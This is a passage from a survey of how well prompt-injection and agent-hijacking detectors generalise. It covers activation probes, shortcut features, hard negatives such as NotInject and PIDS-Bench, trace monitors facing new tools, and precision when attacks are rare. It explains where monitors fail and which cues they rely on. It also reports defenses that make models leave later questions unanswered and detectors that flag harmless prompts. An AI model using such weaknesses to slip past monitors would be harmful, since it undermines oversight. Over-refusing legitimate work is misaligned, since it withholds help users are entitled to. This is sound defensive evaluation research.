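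The Llama probe also flagged 17.4% of ordinary business emails from the Enron collection when it was trained without that collection, compared with 0.8% when it was trained with it. This is probably because Enron supplies most of the harmless email in the data. Without it, most of the remaining emails are attacks from LLMail-Inject and BIPIA, another injection dataset, so the email format itself predicts an attack. A shortcut learned from the other datasets can therefore make a detector less accurate on the omitted dataset than it would be with no shortcut.

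Some of the 8.4-point gap may come from how Fomin calculated the AUROC. Fomin got the 0.912 by pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, which means comparing attacks scored by one probe with benign inputs scored by another. The probes may use different scales, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Six datasets contain both classes, so the same probe scores their attacks and benign inputs. On these, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

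The gap appears on datasets that mix malicious and benign inputs as well as on those with a single class. Across five mixed datasets, accuracy was a weighted average of 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training.

The test was too easy in other respects. When Fomin left out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets in that category resemble each other, so leaving out only one had let the probe learn from the other. Leaving out the indirect injection category made almost no difference (62.3% against 61.6%). Some benign prompts also occur in more than one dataset, so leaving out one dataset does not always keep them out of training.

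### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out what caused the gap, Fomin trained another probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. Researchers can often work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

A logistic regression gives each feature j a coefficient w_j, which is its weight in the decision. Let w_j^(−i) be the coefficient after retraining without dataset i. Fomin defines the feature's coefficient retention as

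r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

A retention near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. If a coefficient of 2.0 falls to 0.06 without one dataset, the retention is at most 0.03. A negative value means that the coefficient changes sign, so the feature goes from being evidence of an attack to evidence against one, or the reverse.

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients in the Llama probe (28%) are shortcuts, as are 22 of 50 in the Gemma probe. The Llama share depends heavily on the cutoff, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts are active much more often in malicious inputs than in benign ones, so they look like good evidence of an attack unless the dataset they depend on is left out.

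A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. For example, if only one dataset contained attacks in several languages, a feature for that technique would lose its weight when that dataset was left out, even though the technique is real.

The features reveal which dataset a text comes from. A classifier trained on them identified the right dataset out of 18 in 96.6% of cases, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

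In Fomin's experiments, removing the 14 features changed the average AUROC on mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carry much of the same information. Seven standard remedies also made little difference. These results do not support the conclusion that shortcuts cause the gap and that removing them would close it.

| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
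| Training against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Deleting the directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing benign and malicious cases within datasets | 0.0 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

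Deleting directions from the activations was the most informative attempt. Each activation is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Fomin removed the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets. This raised recall on LLMail-Inject by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify datasets seem to overlap with those that identify attacks, which would explain why deleting the first damages the second. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

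An AUROC of 0.912 is also well above chance. With its threshold set to flag 3% of benign inputs, the Llama probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections from datasets it had not seen. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 27.4% at the same false-positive rate. Cross-validation overstated the probe's ability, but some of what the probe had learned carried over to new sources.

### Controlled tests of what probes learn

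Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, reached a harsher conclusion about probes that detect harmful requests, a simpler task than detecting injections in an agent's data. For each probe, they took up to 500 texts from one harmful dataset and up to 500 from one benign dataset, and held out 20% for testing. Accuracy on the held-out texts was above 98%. They then tested probes on datasets from other sources, using seven models from three families, and summarized the drops in accuracy as 15 to 99 percentage points.

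Accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on others. It stayed between 79% and 95% on Dolly, a set of benign instructions, but the probes flagged between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench. They classified most unfamiliar inputs as benign, whether or not the inputs were harmful.

The training data made this outcome likely, because each class came from a single source and the probes could separate the classes just by recognizing the source. Fomin's results on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, suggest that more varied training data helps. The probes of Wang and colleagues flagged 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on which harmful dataset they were trained on, while Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, flagged 90.8%. On HarmBench, Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 7.5% or 29%, and Fomin's flagged 42.8%.

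Accuracy also doesn't distinguish a poorly placed threshold from an inability to separate the classes. If all of a probe's scores are lower on a new dataset, the probe can miss nearly every attack at the old threshold and still rank attacks above benign inputs. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, which measures ranking, so their near-zero accuracies do not show that the probes had lost all ability to tell the classes apart.

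Their controlled tests address what the probes had learned:

- They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, on the same data. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. This shows that word counts suffice for these datasets, though the probes may have used something else.
- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests.
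- They had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions to change the form of the instructions. The probes then correctly called 83% to 100% of them benign.
- They tried harmless questions containing alarming words, such as questions about ending a computer process. The probes flagged 40% to 80%.

The substituted requests are the most convincing evidence because they kept the form of a harmful request without its content, and the probes responded to the form. The paraphrase result is harder to interpret. These probes classify most unfamiliar text as benign, so they might have classified the paraphrases as benign only because the style was new. Paraphrasing the original harmful requests as well would have tested this.

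Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe. The models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on two benign and two harmful datasets, which suggests that they encode information about harm that the probes do not use. But this test used the original requests, so it does not show how the models would judge the versions with substituted words.

### Adding an instruction to classify

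David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, try to get more of that information into the activations. After the user's message, they add a short instruction telling the model to classify the input, and the probe uses the activations at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction and continues from the original message, so the answer the user receives doesn't change.

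The study tested the idea on 13 datasets and three models, leaving out one dataset at a time. Nine of the datasets contain malicious inputs. For each of these, it ranked the malicious inputs against one shared set of benign inputs, so it could compute an AUROC even for datasets with no benign inputs. It also compared several versions of the instruction, all of similar length, to see which part mattered.

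| Text added after the message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, compared with adding nothing. The malicious-or-benign instruction raised Llama's average AUROC from 0.898 to 0.936. Across models and datasets, a classification instruction raised AUROC in 22 of 27 cases. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest, and small for Qwen, whose AUROC was already high.

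Asking for a meaningless A or B label produced about the same AUROC as naming the real classes, so the request to classify seems to matter more than the criterion on that measure. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, naming the real classes raised Llama's average recall by 19.6 points, while asking for A or B lowered it by 8.4. Even with the real classes named, recall at that false-positive rate ranged from 30.5% to 94.4% across the nine datasets.

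David and Fomin present the A/B result as an answer to part of the criticism by Wang and colleagues. The labels A and B contain no attack vocabulary, so trigger words in the instruction cannot explain the improvement. The answer is limited because Wang and colleagues were worried about trigger words in the users' requests, which still contain them. David and Fomin did not test requests with substituted words, and they do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

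Another of their experiments is better evidence that probes learn more than the quirks of each dataset. They averaged the difference between malicious and benign activations over all but one of the attack datasets, then used the resulting direction to rank the remaining attacks against the benign inputs. With no added instruction, the AUROC was 0.93 for Llama, 0.96 for Qwen and 0.74 for Gemma. Gemma's rose to about 0.93 with any of the added texts. The activations for attacks from different sources therefore have something in common. Every comparison used the same benign set, so the experiment is weaker evidence about new kinds of harmless input. All 13 datasets also consist of chat messages, and David and Fomin leave tool calls to future work.

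### Traces with unfamiliar tools

Detectors that work from an agent's tool calls must also handle changes in the tools themselves, because operators add and replace them. Abbasi and colleagues found that published evaluations rarely test for this. They audited eleven evaluations of trace detectors, which they identified through targeted searches up to September 2026. Three tested no change between training and test data, and eight tested a limited one, such as new tasks or new types of anomaly. None reported how many of the tools in each test set also appeared in training. Six had no test on a second benchmark or source, and the other five had only a partial one, for example with attacks from elsewhere but no benign traces. Only one evaluation tested attackers who adapt.

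They then ran their own tests with these detectors:

- The behavior detector is a logistic regression on ten features that don't name any tool, such as the number of steps and the average length of results.
- The behavior-and-tools detector adds counts of how often the agent called each tool.
- The sequence detector is a small recurrent network that processes the tool names in order, along with the ten features.
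- The step-embedding detector is their own version of DriftNet, whose code its developers have not released.
- The word classifier is the one from the previous section, which uses the full text of each trace.
- AlignmentCheck, released by Meta, is a prompt that has a language model judge the agent's actions. It needs no training on traces.

They measured tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test set whose tool also appears in the benign training traces. If four of a test trace's five calls use tools found in those training traces, its coverage is 80%.

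Before changing the tools, Abbasi and colleagues checked whether AgentDrift's leaked identities had inflated the results. In the standard split, 99.3% of test traces share their user, company and contacts with a training trace. The researchers made five new splits with no shared identities and retrained the detectors. In 25 comparisons, they found no drop in AUROC distinguishable from zero. The identity lookup had shown that a detector could use the shared identities as a shortcut, but three of the detectors never process names, and the word classifier had many other cues, so it did not need the shortcut.

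Testing on new tasks made no clear difference either. Within a setting such as email or banking, AgentDrift's tasks all use the same tools, so tool names do not reveal the task as they can in RAS-Eval. This affects how to read DriftNet's published F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.983, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain report on a task-disjoint split. That split rules out task memorization, but the training and test data still share the same tools, generator and templates.

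New tools made a large difference to the detector's performance. Abbasi and colleagues first hid only the tool names at test time. They then held out each of AgentDrift's five settings in turn. No two settings share any tools, so every tool in the held-out setting was new to the detector.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, all tool names hidden | AUROC, new setting (range over five) |
|---|---|---|---|
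| Behavior | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Behavior and tools | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.74–0.86 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.64–0.74 |
| Sequence, trained with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.75–0.87 |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | not reported | 0.90–0.96 |
| Word classifier | 0.999 | not reported | 0.98–1.00 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.765 | 0.83–0.93 |

When all tools were known, the sequence detector did best, followed by the behavior-and-tools detector and then the behavior detector. When all tools were hidden, the order was reversed. The order flipped when about half the tool calls used known tools, so an evaluator who compared these three detectors only on familiar tools would pick the worst one for an agent whose tools are mostly new.

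The word classifier performed almost as well on a setting held out of training. The same generator wrote all five settings and left the same kinds of phrasing in each, so holding one out does not remove the cues this classifier uses.

### Why the rankings reverse, and how dropout helps

The behavior-and-tools detector adds up a contribution from the ten features and a contribution from the tool counts. If every tool in a trace is new, all the counts are zero. The contribution from the tools is then the same constant c for every trace:

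score = contribution from behavior + c.

A constant cannot change the ranking, so the ranking depends entirely on the weights of the ten features. Training fitted those weights jointly with the tool counts, so on their own they rank traces worse than the weights of a detector trained only on behavior.

The constant affects how many traces exceed the threshold. Every training trace contained at least one known tool, and the regression happens to score zero tool counts as evidence of an attack. Hiding all tool names raised the false-positive rate from 19.2% to 65.7%.

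The sequence detector fails in a similar way. It represents each tool name by a list of numbers that it learns in training, with one list reserved for unknown tools. Since no training trace contains an unknown tool, the detector is never trained to use that list. When all tool names were hidden, its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

Dropout prepares a detector for unfamiliar tools by hiding tool information during training. For the sequence detector, Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool name with the unknown-tool entry with 20% probability, so the detector had to learn from the other features too. This did not reduce performance on familiar tools, and it raised the AUROC with all names hidden from 0.674 to 0.794. It also kept the false-positive rate at 7% or below. For the behavior-and-tools detector, they added a copy of the training data with all tool counts set to zero.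 In new settings, this detector then ranked traces almost exactly as the behavior detector did. Dropout stops unfamiliar tools from misleading a detector, but it can't replace the information that familiar tools provided.

The reversal may be less common elsewhere. AgentDrift is an extreme case because its settings share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one AgentDojo application at a time, the behavior-and-tools detector did not consistently perform worse than the behavior detector.

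A detector's training threshold can fail on new data even when the detector still ranks malicious behavior above benign behavior. The step-embedding detector kept an AUROC above 0.90 in every new setting. But at the training threshold, its recall fell to 34.5% in banking and 62.0% in email, and its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% in the standard split to 10.6% in the web setting. AUROC alone would not show these failures, so evaluations should also apply the unadjusted training threshold to the new data.

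### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

For the cross-benchmark test, Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on AgentDrift's synthetic traces and tested it on recorded AgentDojo runs. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift, and tool coverage was 7.5%.

An AUROC near 0.5 in such a test could mean that the detector learned the wrong cues, or that its features would be of little use on the new benchmark even if it were trained there. To distinguish these explanations, Abbasi and colleagues also trained each detector on some of AgentDojo's user tasks and tested it on others.

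| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behavior and tools | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word classifier | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The second column shows that the features used by the sequence, step-embedding and word detectors could have worked there, so these detectors failed because of what they learned from AgentDrift. The behavior detector's features are fairly weak on AgentDojo to begin with, and the behavior-and-tools detector is a borderline case.

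AgentDojo has shortcuts of its own, so the second column doesn't measure how well these detectors recognize hijacking. The word classifier's 0.996 mostly reflects the fixed attack strings described in the previous section. The other detectors may also benefit from familiar attacker goals. When Abbasi and colleagues made the attacker's goals new as well, the scores of the three detectors that don't process the text of the traces fell to between 0.645 and 0.719.

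The result also depends on which traces count as harmless. The figures above leave out AgentDojo's 4,987 unsuccessful attacks. Counting them as harmless raises the transferred sequence detector's result from 0.513 to 0.645, because the detector gives unsuccessful attacks lower scores than benign runs. Evaluators therefore need to state how they counted unsuccessful attacks when they report a cross-benchmark figure.

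AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in their tools, tasks, attacks, labels and the origin of their traces, so this test does not isolate which difference caused the failure. It also measures transfer in only one direction between one pair of benchmarks.

Hijacked behavior may still look similar across benchmarks, despite the poor transfer. AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither benchmark, reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the same AgentDojo traces with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It gives the judge the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the judge assesses whether the newest step serves some other goal. This input leaves out the tool results, so the judge cannot rely on attack strings in them.

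AlignmentCheck was also better at telling whether an attack had worked. With Llama as the judge, it flagged 21.2% of unsuccessful attacks, compared with 30.8% for the word classifier trained on AgentDojo. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that comparing actions with the user's request may be closer to what makes behavior malicious, though their experiment cannot establish that this is why AlignmentCheck transferred.

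Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo before releasing it, so the 0.930 may be somewhat high. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck's AUROC of 0.856 was slightly below that of the behavior-and-tools detector, which had been trained on that benchmark. With Llama as the judge, most of AlignmentCheck's alerts would still be false if only 2% of sessions were attacks.

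## Harmless cases that resemble attacks, and attacks that are rare

A detector's results depend on the harmless cases as much as on the attacks. Attacks are easy to separate from harmless cases that look nothing like them. When harmless cases greatly outnumber attacks, even a detector that ranks attacks above most harmless cases can produce mostly false alerts.

### How an easy benign class raises the score

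By the earlier formula for a single cue, AUROC = 1/2 + (p − q)/2, making the cue rarer in benign cases (lowering q) raises the AUROC exactly as much as making it more common in attacks (raising p) by the same amount. Suppose 95% of attacks tell the reader to disregard an earlier message. If the benign cases are encyclopedia sentences that never contain such a phrase, the AUROC is 0.975. If they are helpdesk notices and 60% of them ask staff to disregard an earlier notice, the same rule applied to the same attacks has an AUROC of 0.675.

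Most benign test sets mix easy and hard cases. If a share h of the benign cases are hard negatives, then

AUROC = (1 − h) · AUROC on ordinary cases + h · AUROC on hard negatives.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary benign cases and 0.60 on benign cases that resemble attacks has an overall AUROC of 0.95 when a tenth of the benign cases are of the second kind. Readers can see the weakness only if the evaluator reports the two groups separately.

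An agent's normal work includes many harmless cases that resemble attacks:

- A manager writes that an invoice has to go out before noon and asks for it to be sent immediately.
- A security team tells staff to change their passwords and ignore the link in last week's message.
- A setup guide lists commands to run, some of them with administrator rights.
- A customer forwards a suspicious email and asks whether it is a scam.

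The commands in a setup guide are harmless if the user asked the agent to install the software, but they could be an attack if the user only asked for a summary. A detector that processes the document without the user's request cannot distinguish these cases.

### NotInject

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in injections than in ordinary prompts. GPT-4o mini and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with attacks. GPT-4o mini used the remaining trigger words to write 113 prompts with one such word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and Li and Liu checked by hand that all were harmless. One popular detector made the kind of error they wanted to measure when it classified the question "Can I ignore this warning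 appeared in my code?" as an injection.

They tested several detectors on NotInject, on ordinary benign prompts and on attacks.

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Ordinary benign prompts flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked to classify | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
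| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged hard negatives three times as often as ordinary prompts, making it the clearest case of a specific weakness on hard negatives. The first three detectors also flagged most of the ordinary prompts, so trigger words alone don't explain their errors.

NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flags anything gets a perfect score. LlamaGuard 3 came close to that score but missed most attacks elsewhere. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) reports the same trade-off for small language models asked to classify texts directly. Phi-4-mini flagged 0.9% of NotInject but caught 17.4% of attacks from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked an email assistant. Gemma 3 12B caught 95.7% of those attacks but flagged 41.5% of NotInject.

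The same caution applies to newer results for general safety classifiers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that one of them, Granite, flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none. These figures don't show how many injections either classifier would catch.

To reduce false positives, Li and Liu ran their detector on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They then had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens and retrained the detector with these prompts included. The retrained detector flagged 12.7% of NotInject, down from 35.7%, and caught slightly more attacks. However, GPT-4o mini had also written NotInject, in the same way, so the detector may partly have learned what GPT-4o mini's harmless prompts look like. The published version of the paper,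 *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses the same 339 NotInject prompts.

Li and Liu acknowledge that NotInject may not reflect the variety of real benign inputs, especially in fields such as healthcare and finance. It also consists of single prompts, so it doesn't cover the emails, documents and tool results that an agent reads.

### PIDS-Bench and the origin of hard negatives

*PIDS-Bench*, published in September 2026, has 1,472 hard negatives. Shire and Kim took 872 from public collections of chat and instruction data, choosing prompts that mention topics such as security, system prompts or instructions. They wrote the other 600 themselves in eight equal groups, including security education, attack analysis, role-play and technical documentation. Two annotators judged whether each of 200 prompts was benign and agreed on 199.

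They tested seven detectors. The first three in the table were trained on the benchmark's training data, and the other four are existing products used without retraining.

| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test set | Hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.966 | 40.9% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 38.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 21.6% |
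| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80.4% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.569 | 18.0% |

The DeBERTa-v3 detector, which had the best F1, flagged only 1.2% of ordinary benign prompts but 31.4% of the hard negatives from public collections and 48.1% of those that Shire and Kim wrote. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard flagged fewer hard negatives but missed more than half of the attacks in the ordinary test set.

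Changing the threshold did not fix the problem. In one training run, the DeBERTa-v3 detector wrongly gave 32.1% of the hard negatives a score of at least 0.9. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public hard negatives. The lowest average false-positive rate among the three at that F1 was 22.6%.

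Some of the overlap between attacks and hard negatives is in their vocabulary. A simple keyword rule caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test set and flagged none of the benign prompts there, but it flagged 22.9% of the hard negatives. When those attacks are tested against the hard negatives, a keyword match is therefore evidence that a prompt is benign.

Shire and Kim then added 419 hard negatives to the training data and retrained two of the detectors.

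| Hard negatives in the test | DeBERTa-v3, before | DeBERTa-v3, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Shire and Kim | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

If Shire and Kim had tested only on hard negatives they wrote themselves, the problem would have seemed solved. The added training examples resembled those test cases, so the detectors could learn to recognize a style of harmless prompt. DistilBERT improved less on the public prompts, and that improvement was not statistically significant across five training runs. Adding between 100 and 419 examples made no consistent difference to results on the public prompts either. Shire and Kim did not try training on hard negatives from public collections, which might work better.

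These false-positive rates do not predict how often a detector would flag normal traffic, because Shire and Kim chose prompts that resemble attacks. To estimate that, an operator would need to know how common such prompts are in the application.

### Tests of position, trigger words and topic

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tried to isolate what makes defenses reject harmless inputs. They tested Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with two defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, which teach a model to follow instructions only from the part of its input reserved for instructions. They also tested five separate detectors. The full results support some of the effects reported in the abstract better than others.

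| Test | Effect given in the abstract | Effect in the full results |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rejection of the later task rises from below 10% to as much as 90% | Up to 90%, counting every response without a usable answer |
| Trigger words | One word raises false refusals by up to 50% | Removing three words lowers them by 0.9 to 30.1 points |
| Topic | Accuracy falls by up to 40% | Average accuracy falls by 9.2 to 18.8 points |

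The position test put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and measured how often the model gave no usable answer to each. The following figures are for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

| Model and defense | No answer to first question | No answer to second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
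| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Without a defense, both models failed to answer at most 4% of the time, but they received each question in a separate prompt. In the Llama tests, the prompt also put the second question in a field labeled as input, and these defenses train the model not to follow instructions in its input data. Ignoring the question may therefore be what the defense was meant to do.

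The Mistral prompts put both questions in the instruction field, so those results are better evidence of a position effect. Li, Yu and colleagues also gave Mistral five questions in one prompt. The undefended model kept answering, while the version with StruQ answered the second and later questions far less often.

To test the effect of trigger words, the paper compared ordinary benign prompts with the 113 NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words. ProtectAI v2 flagged 13.8% of the ordinary prompts and 53.9% of the NotInject prompts, and LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% and 58.5%. The paper attributes these increases of 40 to 50 points to a single word, but these NotInject prompts each contain three trigger words and differ from the ordinary prompts in other ways too. The increases were smaller for the other three detectors, at 4.1 to 21.7 points, and were no more than 15.9 points for the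 models with training defenses.

Removing the trigger words from the same prompts is a cleaner test.

| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words explain much of ProtectAI v2's problem and nearly all of PromptGuard 2's, but little of LakeraGuard's. The LakeraGuard figure also conflicts with the results of Li and Liu, who found it flagged 42 of the 339 NotInject prompts. Even if all 42 had three trigger words, that would be 37% of the 113 such prompts. LakeraGuard is a commercial service, so it may have changed between the two studies, or the studies may have used different settings.

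The topic test is the weakest of the three. Li, Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, which are unlike the defenses' training data. Average accuracy fell most for Llama 3 with StruQ, from 31.6% to 12.8%. They did not compare these topics with familiar ones, so the drop could come from general damage to the model during fine-tuning.

### Calculating precision when attacks are rare

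Hard negatives raise the false-positive rate. How much that matters to an operator depends on how rare attacks are. Let π be the share of sessions that are attacks, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Out of N sessions, Nπ are attacks, and the detector flags NπR of them. The other N(1 − π) are harmless, and it flags N(1 − π)F of those. This gives

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The number of false alerts for each true one is

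(1 − π)F / (πR).

Abbasi and colleagues applied this formula to the detectors from the previous section. On AgentDrift, their behavior-and-tools detector had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. Suppose it checks 10,000 sessions, of which 2% are attacks:

1. There are 200 attacks, and it flags about 154 of them.
2. There are 9,800 harmless sessions, and it flags about 1,882 of them.
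3. Precision is 154 / (154 + 1,882), or 0.076, which means 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

For at least half of a detector's alerts to be real attacks, its false-positive rate can be no higher than πR / (1 − π), where π is the share of sessions that are attacks and R is the detector's recall. At a recall of about 80%, this limit is 1.6% if 2% of sessions are attacks, and 0.08% if 0.1% are.

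The 825 harmless traces in this test included 225 hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues also calculated precision with each kind of harmless trace alone.

| Harmless traces | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign only | 0.118 | 0.117 | 7.5 |
| 27% hard negatives | 0.192 | 0.076 | 12.2 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.387 | 0.039 | 24.6 |

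Precision changes threefold even though the detector, its threshold, the attacks and the attack rate stay the same. Any report of precision should therefore describe the harmless cases as well as give the attack rate.

AlignmentCheck, the prompt that transferred well to AgentDojo, has the same difficulty. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, it flagged 90.0% of compromised traces and 17.3% of benign ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is

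0.02 × 0.900 / (0.02 × 0.900 + 0.98 × 0.173) = 0.096,

or about 9.4 false alerts per true one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the AUROC was almost the same, but the false-positive rate was only 3.8% and precision rose to 0.320. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.203 to 0.591, because AgentDojo supplied only 392 benign traces. On AgentDrift, the same judge flagged 31.3% of the harmless traces, and its precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.054.

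### Recall at a very low false-positive rate

Accuracy is a poor measure when attacks are rare, because a detector can score well by flagging nothing. If 2% of sessions are attacks, a detector that never raises an alert is 98% accurate, while the behavior-and-tools detector would be about 81% accurate. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that 0.814% of submissions in the first phase of the LLMail-Inject contest and 0.337% in the second fully succeeded, so a classifier that always predicted failure would be more than 99% accurate in both phases.

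AUROC does not reward a detector for flagging nothing, but it gives little weight to the thresholds an operator could use. It is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate, which is at most 1, and the part of the curve with a false-positive rate below 1% can contribute at most 0.01. A detector could therefore miss every attack at those thresholds and still have an AUROC of almost 0.99.

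In *PromptShield* (early 2025), Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues reported recall at four low false-positive rates. They tested their main detector, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and several existing detectors on about 24,000 texts from datasets they had kept out of their training data.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
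| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

PromptShield's AUROC is almost perfect, but at a false-positive rate of 0.05% it misses more than half of the attacks. PromptGuard has a higher AUROC than InjecGuard, although InjecGuard catches more attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

If one text in a thousand were an attack, PromptShield's precision at these four false-positive rates would be about 9%, 15%, 40% and 49%, respectively. An operator who knows a detector's recall at a stated low false-positive rate can calculate its precision for any attack rate. Accuracy on a balanced test set is not enough for this calculation because it combines missed attacks and false alerts into one number.

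### Fixing the threshold before the test

An operator has to choose a threshold without knowing which future sessions will be attacks. An evaluator who chooses it using the test labels has information the operator won't have, and can fit the threshold to chance features of the test cases. The reported result is then the best the detector could have done on that test set.

Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the same data they used for testing, and acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. The problem is greatest at very low false-positive rates, because few cases determine the threshold. Even if all 24,000 texts had been benign, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean only 24 false positives, and a rate of 0.05% only 12. Their results show how well the detectors rank texts, but a threshold chosen in advance might have produced a different false-positive rate.

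Abbasi and colleagues fixed each trained detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. On test traces from the same benchmark, the sequence detector flagged only 68.2% of the attacks. Adjusting the threshold afterward would have hidden this shortfall, which is part of the result.

Meta had reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the texts that Jacob and colleagues used, it caught 22.8% of attacks at the standard threshold of 0.5, with a false-positive rate of 2.9%. To lower the false-positive rate to about 1%, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, and PromptGuard then caught 12.8% of attacks.

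A low false-positive rate is hard to establish with few benign test cases, even at a fixed threshold. The word classifier raised no false alerts on AgentDrift's test set, but its actual false-positive rate on such traces could still be about 0.4%. At a 2% attack rate, that would lower its precision from 100% to about 77%.

### How rare attacks are

Nobody has published a reliable attack rate for deployed agents. Abbasi and colleagues describe the share of hijacked sessions as small and unknown. They tested rates from 1% to 10% and chose the lower limit because of the size of their test set. Shire and Kim call one attack per thousand inputs realistic, but they did not measure this rate.

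In their web scan, Khodayari and colleagues found a confirmed injection at about one in 100,000 of the addresses in the main crawl. This is not an attack rate for agents, because agents do not visit pages at random and the scan has the limits described earlier.

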